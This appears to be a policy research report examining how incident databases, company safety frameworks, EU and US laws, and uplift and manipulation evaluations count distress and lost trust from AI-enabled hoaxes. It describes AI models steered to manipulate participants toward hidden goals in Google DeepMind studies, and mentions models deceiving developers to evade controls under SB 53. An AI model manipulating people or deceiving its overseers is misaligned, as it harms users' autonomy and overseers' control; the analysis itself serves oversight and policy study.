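| MIT tracker, current 13 types | Psychological Harm | Epistemic Harm | Several |
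| Jiao and colleagues | Emotional distress | Erosion of trust in public information | One individual, one population-level |
| Rowe and colleagues | Psychological distress and emotional harm | Political disinformation | Several |

### Scoring how bad it was

A label shows that someone was distressed but not how badly. In CSET's first edition, annotators gave each incident a single severity score. The AI Incident Database defines "negligible" harm as minor inconvenience or expense, and "minor" harm as limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties. "Moderate" harm includes non-fatal injuries, and the higher levels involve grave injuries, deaths or serious disruption. None of the definitions mentions distress. An annotator scoring an incident that terrified 1,200 students for an hour would have had to classify it as an inconvenience or as damage to something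 else, such as social stability.

The MIT tracker scores each type of harm separately, so distress need not be rated on the same scale as death. Scores originally ran from 0 to 10. In June 2025 the tracker switched to five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, with clearer definitions so that similar incidents would get similar scores (AI Incident Tracker, 2025).

However, Negligible also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A hoax that frightened hundreds of people gets the same Negligible score for psychological harm as one that frightened nobody if the news reports didn't mention the fear, so an analyst can't tell the two apart from their scores.

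The tool's two-step process can also leave out distress. As Mylius described it, the language model first summarises the reports and identifies the harms. It then rates their severity separately, without the original articles' commentary, because that commentary had led to mistakes. This should stop a dramatic headline about "panic" from raising the score. But if the first step leaves out a parent's fear, the severity rating can't reflect it.

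Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. These differences were more common for harms rated by interpreting a description than for harms rated from a number. The scale ran to 10 at the time, so a one-point difference mattered less than it would now.

Human reviewers also disagree with one another. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research scored each of ten incidents for ten types of harm, using only the evidence in the incident reports. Across the 100 pairs of scores, their agreement on severity was 0.31, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

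Kappa compares how much two people agree with how much they would agree by chance. In its simplest form it is

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *c* is the share expected if each person had handed out the same scores at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. The penalty is the square of the distance between the two scores, so a difference of three levels counts nine times as much as a difference of one.

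Reviewers can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa. Suppose two reviewers each make the same 100 judgements about whether a harm occurred. Both say no 83 times, both say yes 4 times, and only one says yes the other 13 times (7 for one reviewer and 6 for the other). They agree on 87% of the judgements, but on only 4 of the 17 where at least one of them saw harm. Because both usually say no, they would agree on about 81% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.31.

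These figures are invented, but something similar may have happened in the pilot, because most incidents cause only a few of the ten types of harm. Researchers usually call a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair". Several language models matched or beat this level when MIT compared their severity scores with the scores the two reviewers settled on after discussion. This is a low standard, because the two reviewers often disagreed with each other, but the result is still encouraging for anyone who wants to classify thousands of incidents cheaply.

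The pilot also provides little evidence about distress, because it used ten types of harm, presumably the original ten, and psychological and epistemic harm were added to the scale later. Reviewers might agree even less about these two types, given CSET's experience with intangible harms, but a test on ten incidents can't establish that.

Annotators may agree more often when the question is narrower. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people judged whether incidents matched a specific question. Their average kappa was 0.56 for a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for one about AI chatbots. Jiao and colleagues also agreed more than the MIT reviewers when they chose a type of harm without scoring its severity, reaching 0.73 on a related measure. The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, and the first study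 had only three or four people rating each topic. Still, annotators would probably agree more often on whether a report describes someone frightened by a false alarm than on whether that fright was level two or level three.

### Adding up the scores

Adding up severity scores creates another problem, because a level-three score for one type of harm does not mean the same as a level-three score for another. Mylius did not claim that the levels were equivalent. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version of the tracker's data with 30 severity scores for each incident, apparently one for each of ten harms in three forms: direct, indirect and inferred. Adding these scores would treat a moderate privacy breach as equal to a moderate injury. Using only the highest score avoids that but ignores the incident's other harms.

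Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, when they tested a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. Their ten test cases included the mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, and psychological harm to chatbot users. Neither case reached level four out of five for any type of harm, though each reached level three for several. The main harms, such as distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, did not fit the descriptions of the levels. The procedure also had no way to combine several moderate harms into a serious one.

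Gomez and colleagues argue that the scores were too low, partly because regulators had treated the harm as severe. The regulators' response doesn't prove this, since they may have been reacting to public anger as well as to damage. But even if level three was right, the missing descriptions left reviewers with no good basis for choosing any level.

The procedure eventually flagged both cases, after the researchers assessed many related events together. A wave of hoaxes could be assessed the same way, though a single hoax could not. Assessing them together matters most for trust, which each hoax may reduce only slightly. The tracker rates incidents one at a time, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its scale therefore misses diffuse harms that build up across many events. Its example is job loss, but the same applies to a dispatcher's growing doubt about emergency calls. Fifty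 hoaxes could each be rated Negligible for epistemic harm even if together they had slowed the response to real emergencies.

Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud: they track their usual level of losses and react when losses rise abnormally. A city could do the same with hoax calls and response times. However, this requires consistent categories and enough data to know what is normal, and incident databases do not yet provide either for distress or lost trust.

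### Whether databases exaggerate deception

A sceptic could reply that these databases already cover AI deception well, because they are built from news reports and deepfakes make good news stories. The MIT tracker's data fit this view. In the version with 30 scores per incident, 567 of 1,498 incidents (38%) fell under malicious actors, and another 196 under misinformation. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the vast majority of the incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems in the database was generating deepfake videos. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

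By contrast, scams and deepfakes each made up less than 3% of the Reddit posts about AI harm. This fits the idea that the news exaggerates deception. But people on Reddit write largely about products they use, and 45% of the posts expressed frustration or dissatisfaction with an AI tool. Many scam victims also don't know whether AI was involved.

The share of incidents involving deception (fraud, scams and manipulation) rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and it is also unclear why. Such cases may have become more common as voice and image generators got cheaper, or reporters may have become more interested in them. Both are likely, and a count of news stories can't separate the two effects.

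The sceptic may therefore be right that deceptions are overrepresented in these databases, but the databases can still record too little of the harm that deceptions do. Suppose that in one year AI is involved in 1,000 deceptions and 1,000 ordinary errors, such as wrongly refused benefits, and reporters cover 100 of the deceptions and 20 of the errors. If a database lists only the incidents that reporters cover, deceptions make up 83% of its entries, although they were half of all incidents, and 900 deceptions are missing.

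Now suppose that 600 of the 1,000 deceptions badly frightened someone. If the news covers frightening and harmless deceptions equally often, 60 of the frightening ones enter the database. Suppose also that annotators label distress in only 15 of those 60, and record the rest as financial loss, misinformation or something else. The database then shows distress from 15 deceptions instead of 600, because missing incidents reduce the count tenfold and missing labels reduce it another fourfold.

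The real ratios are unknown and surely vary by type of hoax. A deepfake of a famous politician is likely to reach the news even if it fools nobody. A fake kidnapping call that terrifies one family for ten minutes probably won't, especially if the family pays nothing, because fraud victims who lose little seldom report the fraud. The deceptions in a database may therefore be less distressing on average than the ones left out.

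To find the missing incidents, researchers would need sources other than the news, such as police call logs, public surveys, or reports that the law requires companies to make. More news stories would not fix the problem, because reporters would still choose the most newsworthy cases.

Missing labels are easier to fix, because the incidents are already in the database. The tracker's developers reclassified every incident when they changed the scale in June 2025, and they could do so again, this time asking whether any report describes a person frightened or upset by something untrue. The answers should be "yes", "no" and "not mentioned". "No" would require some evidence, such as a resident telling a reporter that nobody on the street had believed the picture. If most hoaxes were marked "not mentioned", analysts would at least know that the database could not show whether those hoaxes had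 frightened anyone.

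## Which harms trigger frontier safety frameworks and laws

Unlike incident databases, which record past harm, frontier safety frameworks address harm that might happen. A developer first chooses which harms are severe enough to plan for and works out which abilities a model would need to cause them. It then tests new models for those abilities, and adds safeguards or delays the release if a model has them. If a harm falls below the severity threshold, the framework gives the developer no reason to test for it. These choices also matter outside the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

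### OpenAI and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The worst injury linked to Hawaii's false missile alert was one cardiac arrest. OpenAI does not say whether economic damage includes a money value for distress. Including it would make little difference. At £147 per believer, the figure for the invented hoax, about 1.4 billion people would have to believe a hoax for it to do £200 billion of harm.

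A hoax might come closer to the threshold if "grave injury" included psychiatric illness. If 2% of believers became ill, 100,000 believers would produce 2,000 patients. But the people who stay unwell in the hypothetical hoax lose a tenth of their quality of life for six months, which few doctors would call grave. To reach the threshold, a hoax would have to cause thousands of cases of disabling illness, and Granot found no sign in psychiatric records that weeks of real missile attacks had done this in Israel.

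The definition leaves out fear and distrust that cause no deaths or financial losses, but it covers those losses when false beliefs lead to them. If a fake warning of an attack started a war, the deaths would count, as they would in a war with any other cause. Lost trust could also reach the threshold if months of fakes about banks led to a financial crisis.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. OpenAI removed it in the 2025 version, saying that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm and that many of the risks from persuasion needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating covert influence operations.

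To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm with older tools, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with so few resources. The harm must also be either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI did not apply these tests one by one to persuasion, but they can be applied to false-belief harm. Mass fear is immediate. Whether it is net new is debatable, since the Twin Falls caller terrified 1,200 students without AI, though a synthetic voice may let one person threaten many more schools. Loss of trust builds up slowly, and Xia's study of Chinese families suggests that trust can recover, so this harm is probably neither immediate nor irreversible. For both harms, severity is the hardest test to meet.

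Leaving persuasion out of the "research categories" that OpenAI introduced in the same document is harder to justify than declining to track it. These categories cover abilities that do not meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there, although it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Including persuasion would have committed OpenAI to working out how persuasion might cause severe harm and to developing ways to measure it.

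Most of the alternatives OpenAI named also concern politics, so they would do little about a fake snake or a fake kidnapping. One exception is its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops a standard for recording where a picture came from. If the Santa Ana photograph had included such a record, the police might have known within minutes that it was fake, which would have prevented the fear without anyone having to measure it.

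OpenAI's second document, the 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, restored harmful manipulation as a category, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI wrote it to meet its legal duties, chiefly under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for advanced models. Its threshold is also much lower. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

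OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". For the other three categories (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control), it estimates the probability and severity of harm and defines three tiers of capability, but it has published no such tiers for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often better than testing beforehand for dealing with influence operations. This is a good argument, because an operation's success depends partly on its audience and the accounts that spread it, which a test of the model cannot reproduce. But monitoring may detect a deception only after people have believed it.

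### Google's lower tier

Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation. A model reaches this level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specified situations where a lot is at stake. It must also be reasonable to expect that these changes will result in harm "at severe scale" beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI.

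Most hoaxes would fail several parts of this test. The people who believed the Santa Ana photograph never interacted with the model that made it, and a dispatcher who hears a recorded synthetic voice doesn't interact with a model either. A chatbot that talked thousands of people into believing in an epidemic would come closer to meeting the test. But the level requires a change in behaviour as well as belief, so someone who only lay awake worrying might not count.

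Google gives no figures for "severe", so its framework has no numerical cutoff that excludes mass fear, whereas OpenAI's first threshold nearly excludes it. Google could decide either way on whether a national panic was severe, and an outsider would have no number to use in challenging the decision.

In April 2026 Google introduced a lower tier for harm that is "significant" but not severe. According to Flynn and colleagues, the aim was to spot less extreme risks sooner. The tier covers only two areas. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other is AI research and misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. A wave of terrifying hoaxes would therefore fall outside it. Manipulation and cyberattacks have no lower tier, though Google says it may add others.

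A model that could do significant but not severe harm through manipulation therefore triggers nothing in this framework. Google describes its research on severe manipulation as "nascent", which may explain why it did not add a second, finer threshold. Google also thinks that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other risks and that society can defend itself against it. Both points may be true of propaganda, but they are less convincing for a fake emergency, when people have minutes to decide what to believe.

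### Anthropic's separate lists

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets no numerical threshold for harm in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A complete collapse of trust in public information might fit that description. But the policy's capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. It has no threshold for manipulation, so it would not require Anthropic to test whether a model could cause such a collapse.

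Manipulation is also missing from the rules Anthropic has proposed for governments. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists four catastrophic risks in that proposal: biological weapons, the large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research.

Yet Anthropic does assess manipulation in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53 and other regulations. When Anthropic announced that framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, its description of the framework included harmful manipulation, probably because of the EU's code, since California's law has no category for manipulation. OpenAI similarly leaves manipulation out of the framework that reflects its own priorities but includes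 it in the one it wrote for regulators.

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) sorts harms into physical, psychological, economic and societal ones, plus harms to individual autonomy. For each type, the company considers factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how long it would last. Fear would go under psychological harm and lost trust under societal harm. This approach complements the company's scaling policy, but it doesn't set a level of fear at which Anthropic would have to hold back a model.

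### The EU's code and the AI Act

The EU has gone furthest towards counting false belief itself. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. According to CSET, developers who follow the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

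The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting "human behaviour or beliefs", whether the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Distorting beliefs alone can therefore be enough, whereas Google's critical level requires changes in both beliefs and behaviour, and OpenAI's definition mentions only behaviour. Under the code, a campaign that made a whole city believe an attack was under way could qualify even if nobody died or acted unusually. This comes close to recognising process harm. A call to one family would not qualify, because it targets neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker. The mistaken crime alert in Waco would not qualify either, because nobody planned it.

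When a harm meets the definition, the developer must estimate its probability and severity and then decide whether the risk is acceptable, so meeting the definition does not by itself stop a release. The developer may express severity in euros or in words such as "moderate", so it could take distress into account without putting a monetary value on it. For the four specified risks, however, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's public document contains no such tiers for manipulation. OpenAI may still be complying with the code, because developers need to publish only a summary of their frameworks, but outsiders cannot check.

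Developers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The code's examples include risks to "public mental health" and risks from false content, which seem to cover hoaxes. But hoaxers can already make convincing pictures and voices with much simpler tools, so a developer could reasonably conclude that most hoaxes are not specific to the most advanced models.

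Article 5 of the AI Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this leads someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm". The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban include psychological harm as well as physical and financial harm. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, duration and reversibility, and the number of people affected. One of their examples is a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice to carry out a scam.

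Months of post-traumatic stress could therefore be significant harm, but an uneasy evening probably could not. The ban is also harder to apply to a pure hoax, because the harm has to come from the way the deception changed someone's decisions. The woman in Lawrence, Kansas, was terrified by what she heard, regardless of what she then decided to do. The judge in *Wilkinson v Downton* faced the same difficulty. On a strict reading, the ban applies more clearly to a daughter who pays a ransom than to one who is only frightened.

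The Act's threshold for reporting an incident is far lower than any of the companies' thresholds. Under Article 3(49), a "serious incident" includes the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health. It also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission clarifies in the code that harm to health can be "mental and/or physical". A developer that follows the code has 15 days to report such harm after learning that its model was involved, even if only indirectly.

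A developer would have to report a hoax made with its advanced model if the hoax gave one person a serious psychiatric illness. An hour of terror followed by a full recovery would probably not count as serious harm to health, even if thousands of people went through it. Lost trust would count only if it led to one of the listed harms, such as someone dying because a dispatcher doubted a real emergency call.

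The developer also has to find out about the illness. Under the code, developers should look at police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. These sources often omit distress, for the reasons that affect any database built from the news. A broad legal definition of harm is of limited use if the developer's evidence covers only wasted police time.

### Three American state laws

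California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

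None of these covers a person who uses AI to make a hoax picture or call. An AI agent that made fake kidnapping calls on its own could be committing extortion, but the law would count the ransoms, and only if they exceeded $1 billion in one incident. The law also mentions assault, but that doesn't cover fear alone, because the crime of assault in California, unlike the tort, requires an attempt to injure someone and the ability to do it.

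The requirement of a single incident also excludes most loss of trust. Fifty hoaxes may together make dispatchers slower to believe real callers, but each is a separate event. SB 53 does treat one kind of deception as an incident in its own right, when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

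New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Neither approach treats fear or distrust as a harm in itself. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but would find neglected distress only if the framework covered distress.

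The table compares the main tests for pure cases, in which nobody dies, is physically injured or loses money.

| Framework or law | What it covers | Could mass fear alone meet it? | Could lost trust alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Only through mass psychiatric illness | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Risks including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident, and manipulation campaigns | Unlikely | Possibly, after an influence campaign |
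| Google, critical level | Manipulation that leads to "severe" harm | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Google, lower tier | "Significant" harm, but not from manipulation | No | No |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | Weapons, misaligned AI and automated research | No | No |
| EU code, harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs on a large scale | Possibly | Possibly |
| EU code, incident reports | Includes serious harm to one person's mental health | Yes, if someone becomes seriously ill | No |
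| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | No | No |

### The case for deaths and dollars

High thresholds make sense because crossing one can delay a model's release or halt its development. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches its "High" level of capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For its "Critical" level, it has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Both measures would be excessive for a model that can frighten a neighbourhood with a picture of a snake in a tree. Almost any good image generator can do this, so a threshold low enough to include that harm would apply to nearly all of them and would not help a developer identify the most dangerous models. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

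Deaths and property losses are also easier to check than distress. For the same year of fraud, the Home Office estimated the distress at £1.3 billion and Which? estimated it at £9.3 billion. If a law applied above £5 billion of distress, it would cover those frauds under the Which? method but not the Home Office one. A developer could reasonably object to having its duties depend on the choice of questionnaire.

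Vague harms are also easier to exaggerate. A company could claim that a rival's product had caused widespread anxiety, and a government embarrassed by a genuine video could cite public alarm to justify restricting the tools that spread the video. Death counts can also be wrong, as the disputed toll of the first Scud attack on Israel shows, but inventing even fifty deaths is much harder than inventing widespread unease.

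The argument about checking is weaker before a model's release, though, because nobody can count deaths that have not happened. OpenAI tests whether a model gives useful information about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to releasing the weapon. Experts then judge how much danger a good score implies. The harm from such a weapon would be easy to observe, but the estimate of its likelihood rests on judgement. Developers could similarly test how convincingly a model deceives people, without first agreeing on how much harm an hour of fear does. Being able to count deaths matters more for a law such as SB 53, under which officials may have to decide whether a catastrophe has already occurred.

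Leaving a harm out of a framework can also reduce testing and reporting on it. OpenAI promises to publish evaluation results for each tracked category when it releases a major model, and it may ask outsiders to test those capabilities. These provisions stopped applying to persuasion when OpenAI stopped tracking it. The omission can then persist, because OpenAI tracks only risks that it can measure and has less reason to develop measurements for risks that it doesn't track. The research categories were meant to solve this problem.

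Different duties should probably have different thresholds. Withholding a model is far more burdensome than measuring distress or reporting a case of serious illness, so it makes sense to require evidence of very serious harm for the first and much less for the others. The EU already works this way, since one person's psychiatric illness can trigger a report but does not automatically take a model off the market. Google's lower tier for weapons likewise sets lighter requirements for less extreme harm. Google could extend that tier to manipulation without having to apply the same requirements to a hoax as to a nerve agent.

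### Whether the other safeguards count distress

All three companies say they deal with lesser harms outside their frontier frameworks. OpenAI's wider safety measures cover many harms below its threshold, Google has broader responsibility practices, and Anthropic relies on its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. These safeguards may well prevent more hoaxes than any frontier framework could, but that does not mean they count the distress hoaxes cause.

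Anthropic's approach, which sorts harm into five types, comes closest to counting the harm of false belief. The company considers how many people a harm affects and how long it lasts, which are also parts of the Home Office formula for the cost of distress. But Anthropic describes its approach as a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system. It has published no scale for how badly a frightened person suffers and no method for comparing that suffering with stolen money. Its staff may weigh fear carefully in each case, but outsiders can't tell how much weight they give it.

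Usage policies work more like the laws against false messages. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, lists a ban on creating psychologically or emotionally harmful content. A company can enforce such a rule without finding a victim, which lets it act before anyone is frightened. Its enforcement figures would therefore be a poor measure of distress. They would include blocked requests for fake emergency calls, which frighten nobody, and could omit a request that got through and terrified a school, because the company may never learn of it.

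Misuse monitoring could supply some of the missing information, but the people most affected are badly placed to report the harm. OpenAI looks for safety incidents through automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. A student who hides because an AI-generated voice falsely reported a gunman is usually not the user who made the hoax, and doesn't know which model produced the voice. User reports will therefore cover people whom a chatbot upset directly better than people like this student. OpenAI and Anthropic also study the emotional effects of AI, but research on users' wellbeing would miss bystanders who believed someone else's fake.

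A developer that traces a hoax to one of its accounts may be able to learn more about it than a newspaper could. It knows what the user asked for and when, and it could ask the police how many people the hoax reached and whether any of them needed help. Even a rough answer would show whether the developer should record fear as a harm in the case file. Finding out how long the fear lasted would still require a survey.

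Many hoaxes would remain outside this system because of the tools people use to make them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the experts who drafted the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the strictest rules. A voice-cloning program can take far less computation to train. Adding distress to every frontier framework would not affect the maker of such a program, so protection against its misuse would depend on the maker's own rules and on ordinary laws against fraud and hoaxes.

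## What evaluations of AI deception and misuse measure

Developers use tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, so a harm that no test measures is unlikely to affect the decision, even if the framework's definition covers it. Some tests measure how much a model helps someone who wants to do damage, and others measure how much it can change what people think or do.

### Scoring a working attack

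An uplift test compares people who have an AI model with similar people who have only older tools, such as a search engine. The testers give everyone the same task and decide beforehand what counts as success. If a share *p* of the AI group succeeds and a share *q* of the other group does, the uplift is either the difference, *p* − *q*, or the ratio, *p*/*q*.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. Assessors checked the results against fixed standards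 without knowing who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's was 0.79, but with so few successes the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. However, the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

Other uplift tests stop at a written answer, which takes less work to grade. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether an early version of Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. Graders looked for 14 features that a plan would need to succeed in a laboratory. Such tests can give very different results from laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers 57 novices who worked on computer-based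 biology tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that AI made these novices 4.16 times as accurate.

All these tests measure success by whether something works or an answer is correct. Suppose someone uses a model to threaten a city with a weapon that does not exist and could never work, and 100,000 people believe the threat. The rate of successful attacks is zero with or without the model, so the difference is zero and the ratio is undefined. The results would be the same whether everyone fled the city or nobody noticed the threat.

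Hong and colleagues measured one unpleasant feeling, the participants' own frustration, which was similar in both groups. They wanted to know whether AI helps novices acquire dangerous skills, so they had no reason to ask how frightened anyone else would be. If bluffs counted as successes, a model that wrote an alarming story could look as dangerous as one that helped make a real weapon.

Hoaxers may barely need AI, as the Twin Falls call suggests, but uplift tests are designed to measure whether AI adds anything. Testers could keep the two groups and change the definition of success from an attack that works to a false alarm that people take seriously.

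### Whether anyone scores hoaxes

There seems to be no published evaluation that scores AI models by how many people their hoaxes would fool or frighten. The closest method grades individual falsehoods that have already spread. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 112 items checked by the British charity Full Fact, all of which were, or may have been, made or altered by AI.

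Fact-checkers ask three main questions about each item: whether it would give people a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular consequence, and whether those believers could act on it and might want to. The method counts only verifiable injuries to people's interests. It expressly excludes a false understanding by itself and a "fleeting negative emotion such as fear or anger".

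This is close to Feinberg's view that a passing fright may leave a person's interests intact. It also means a hoax could terrify a town for an evening and be graded inconsequential if nobody did anything harmful because of it. The method does count some intangible harm, including a loss of public engagement with the police and abuse serious enough to affect someone's health.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that 46 of the items could cause or contribute to a substantive consequence and 66 had little or no such potential, in 24 cases because too few people had believed the item. A test of hoaxes would need to account for how many people believe them, because a realistic fake that fools almost nobody does almost no false-belief harm. The proportions don't apply to AI fakes in general, since fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking.

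### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Manipulation tests come closer to assessing false-belief harm because they measure effects on people. The most detailed example is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Their methods also support the company's checks for its critical level of manipulation.

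The studies build on the distinction between process harm and outcome harm in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). On this account, process harm is the wrong of manipulation itself, which undermines a person's ability to reason for themselves. It occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm is any bad result that follows, such as lost money or self-harm, and an honest argument can cause it too. In one of the paper's examples, a person is persuaded, for good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

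False-belief harm is a kind of outcome harm, and it can occur without an attempt at manipulation. The mistaken crime alert in Waco, for example, caused a false belief although nobody seems to have been trying to manipulate anyone. An attempt at manipulation can also fail to cause a false belief, as when the target of a kidnapping hoax recognises it at once.

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In the control condition, people read cards with arguments that favoured one side. In the other two, they chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In the "steered" condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the "unsteered" condition, they gave it the same kind of goal without those tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

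Participants rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favoured. For people who started neutral or already on that side, they counted the belief as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

They also measured two kinds of behaviour. The first was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. For the second, participants could donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen funds, or give it up for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

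The table shows odds ratios relative to the cards, with the steered model first and the unsteered model second. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
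| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The largest effects were in finance. Among people who initially took the opposite side, 65% switched after talking to the steered model and 62% after talking to the unsteered one, compared with 35% of those who read cards. In health, the unsteered model strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. The health cards imitated reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of the difference between topics. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

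The amount of manipulation did not reliably predict its success. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the steered model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% of the unsteered model's, yet the two models had similar effects on people's policy beliefs and behaviour. In health, however, steering raised the share of people who switched sides from 41% to 55%. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether more frequent manipulation explains the health result.

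Some tactics may even have backfired. Beliefs and behaviour tended to change less in policy conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. Beliefs tended to change more when the model blamed another group or cast doubt on people's other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

The result for fear matters because these measures can miss distress. A participant might believe an exaggerated warning about crime, feel frightened by it and still oppose facial recognition. The count of tactics would include the warning, but the measure of success would show no effect.

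### No measure of distress

El-Sayed and colleagues had listed psychological harm among the harms from AI persuasion, but the questionnaires that Akbulut and colleagues published do not measure distress. They cover experience with AI, attitudes to it, financial risk and health habits. People who talked to the model also rated how knowledgeable, balanced, repetitive and helpful it was.

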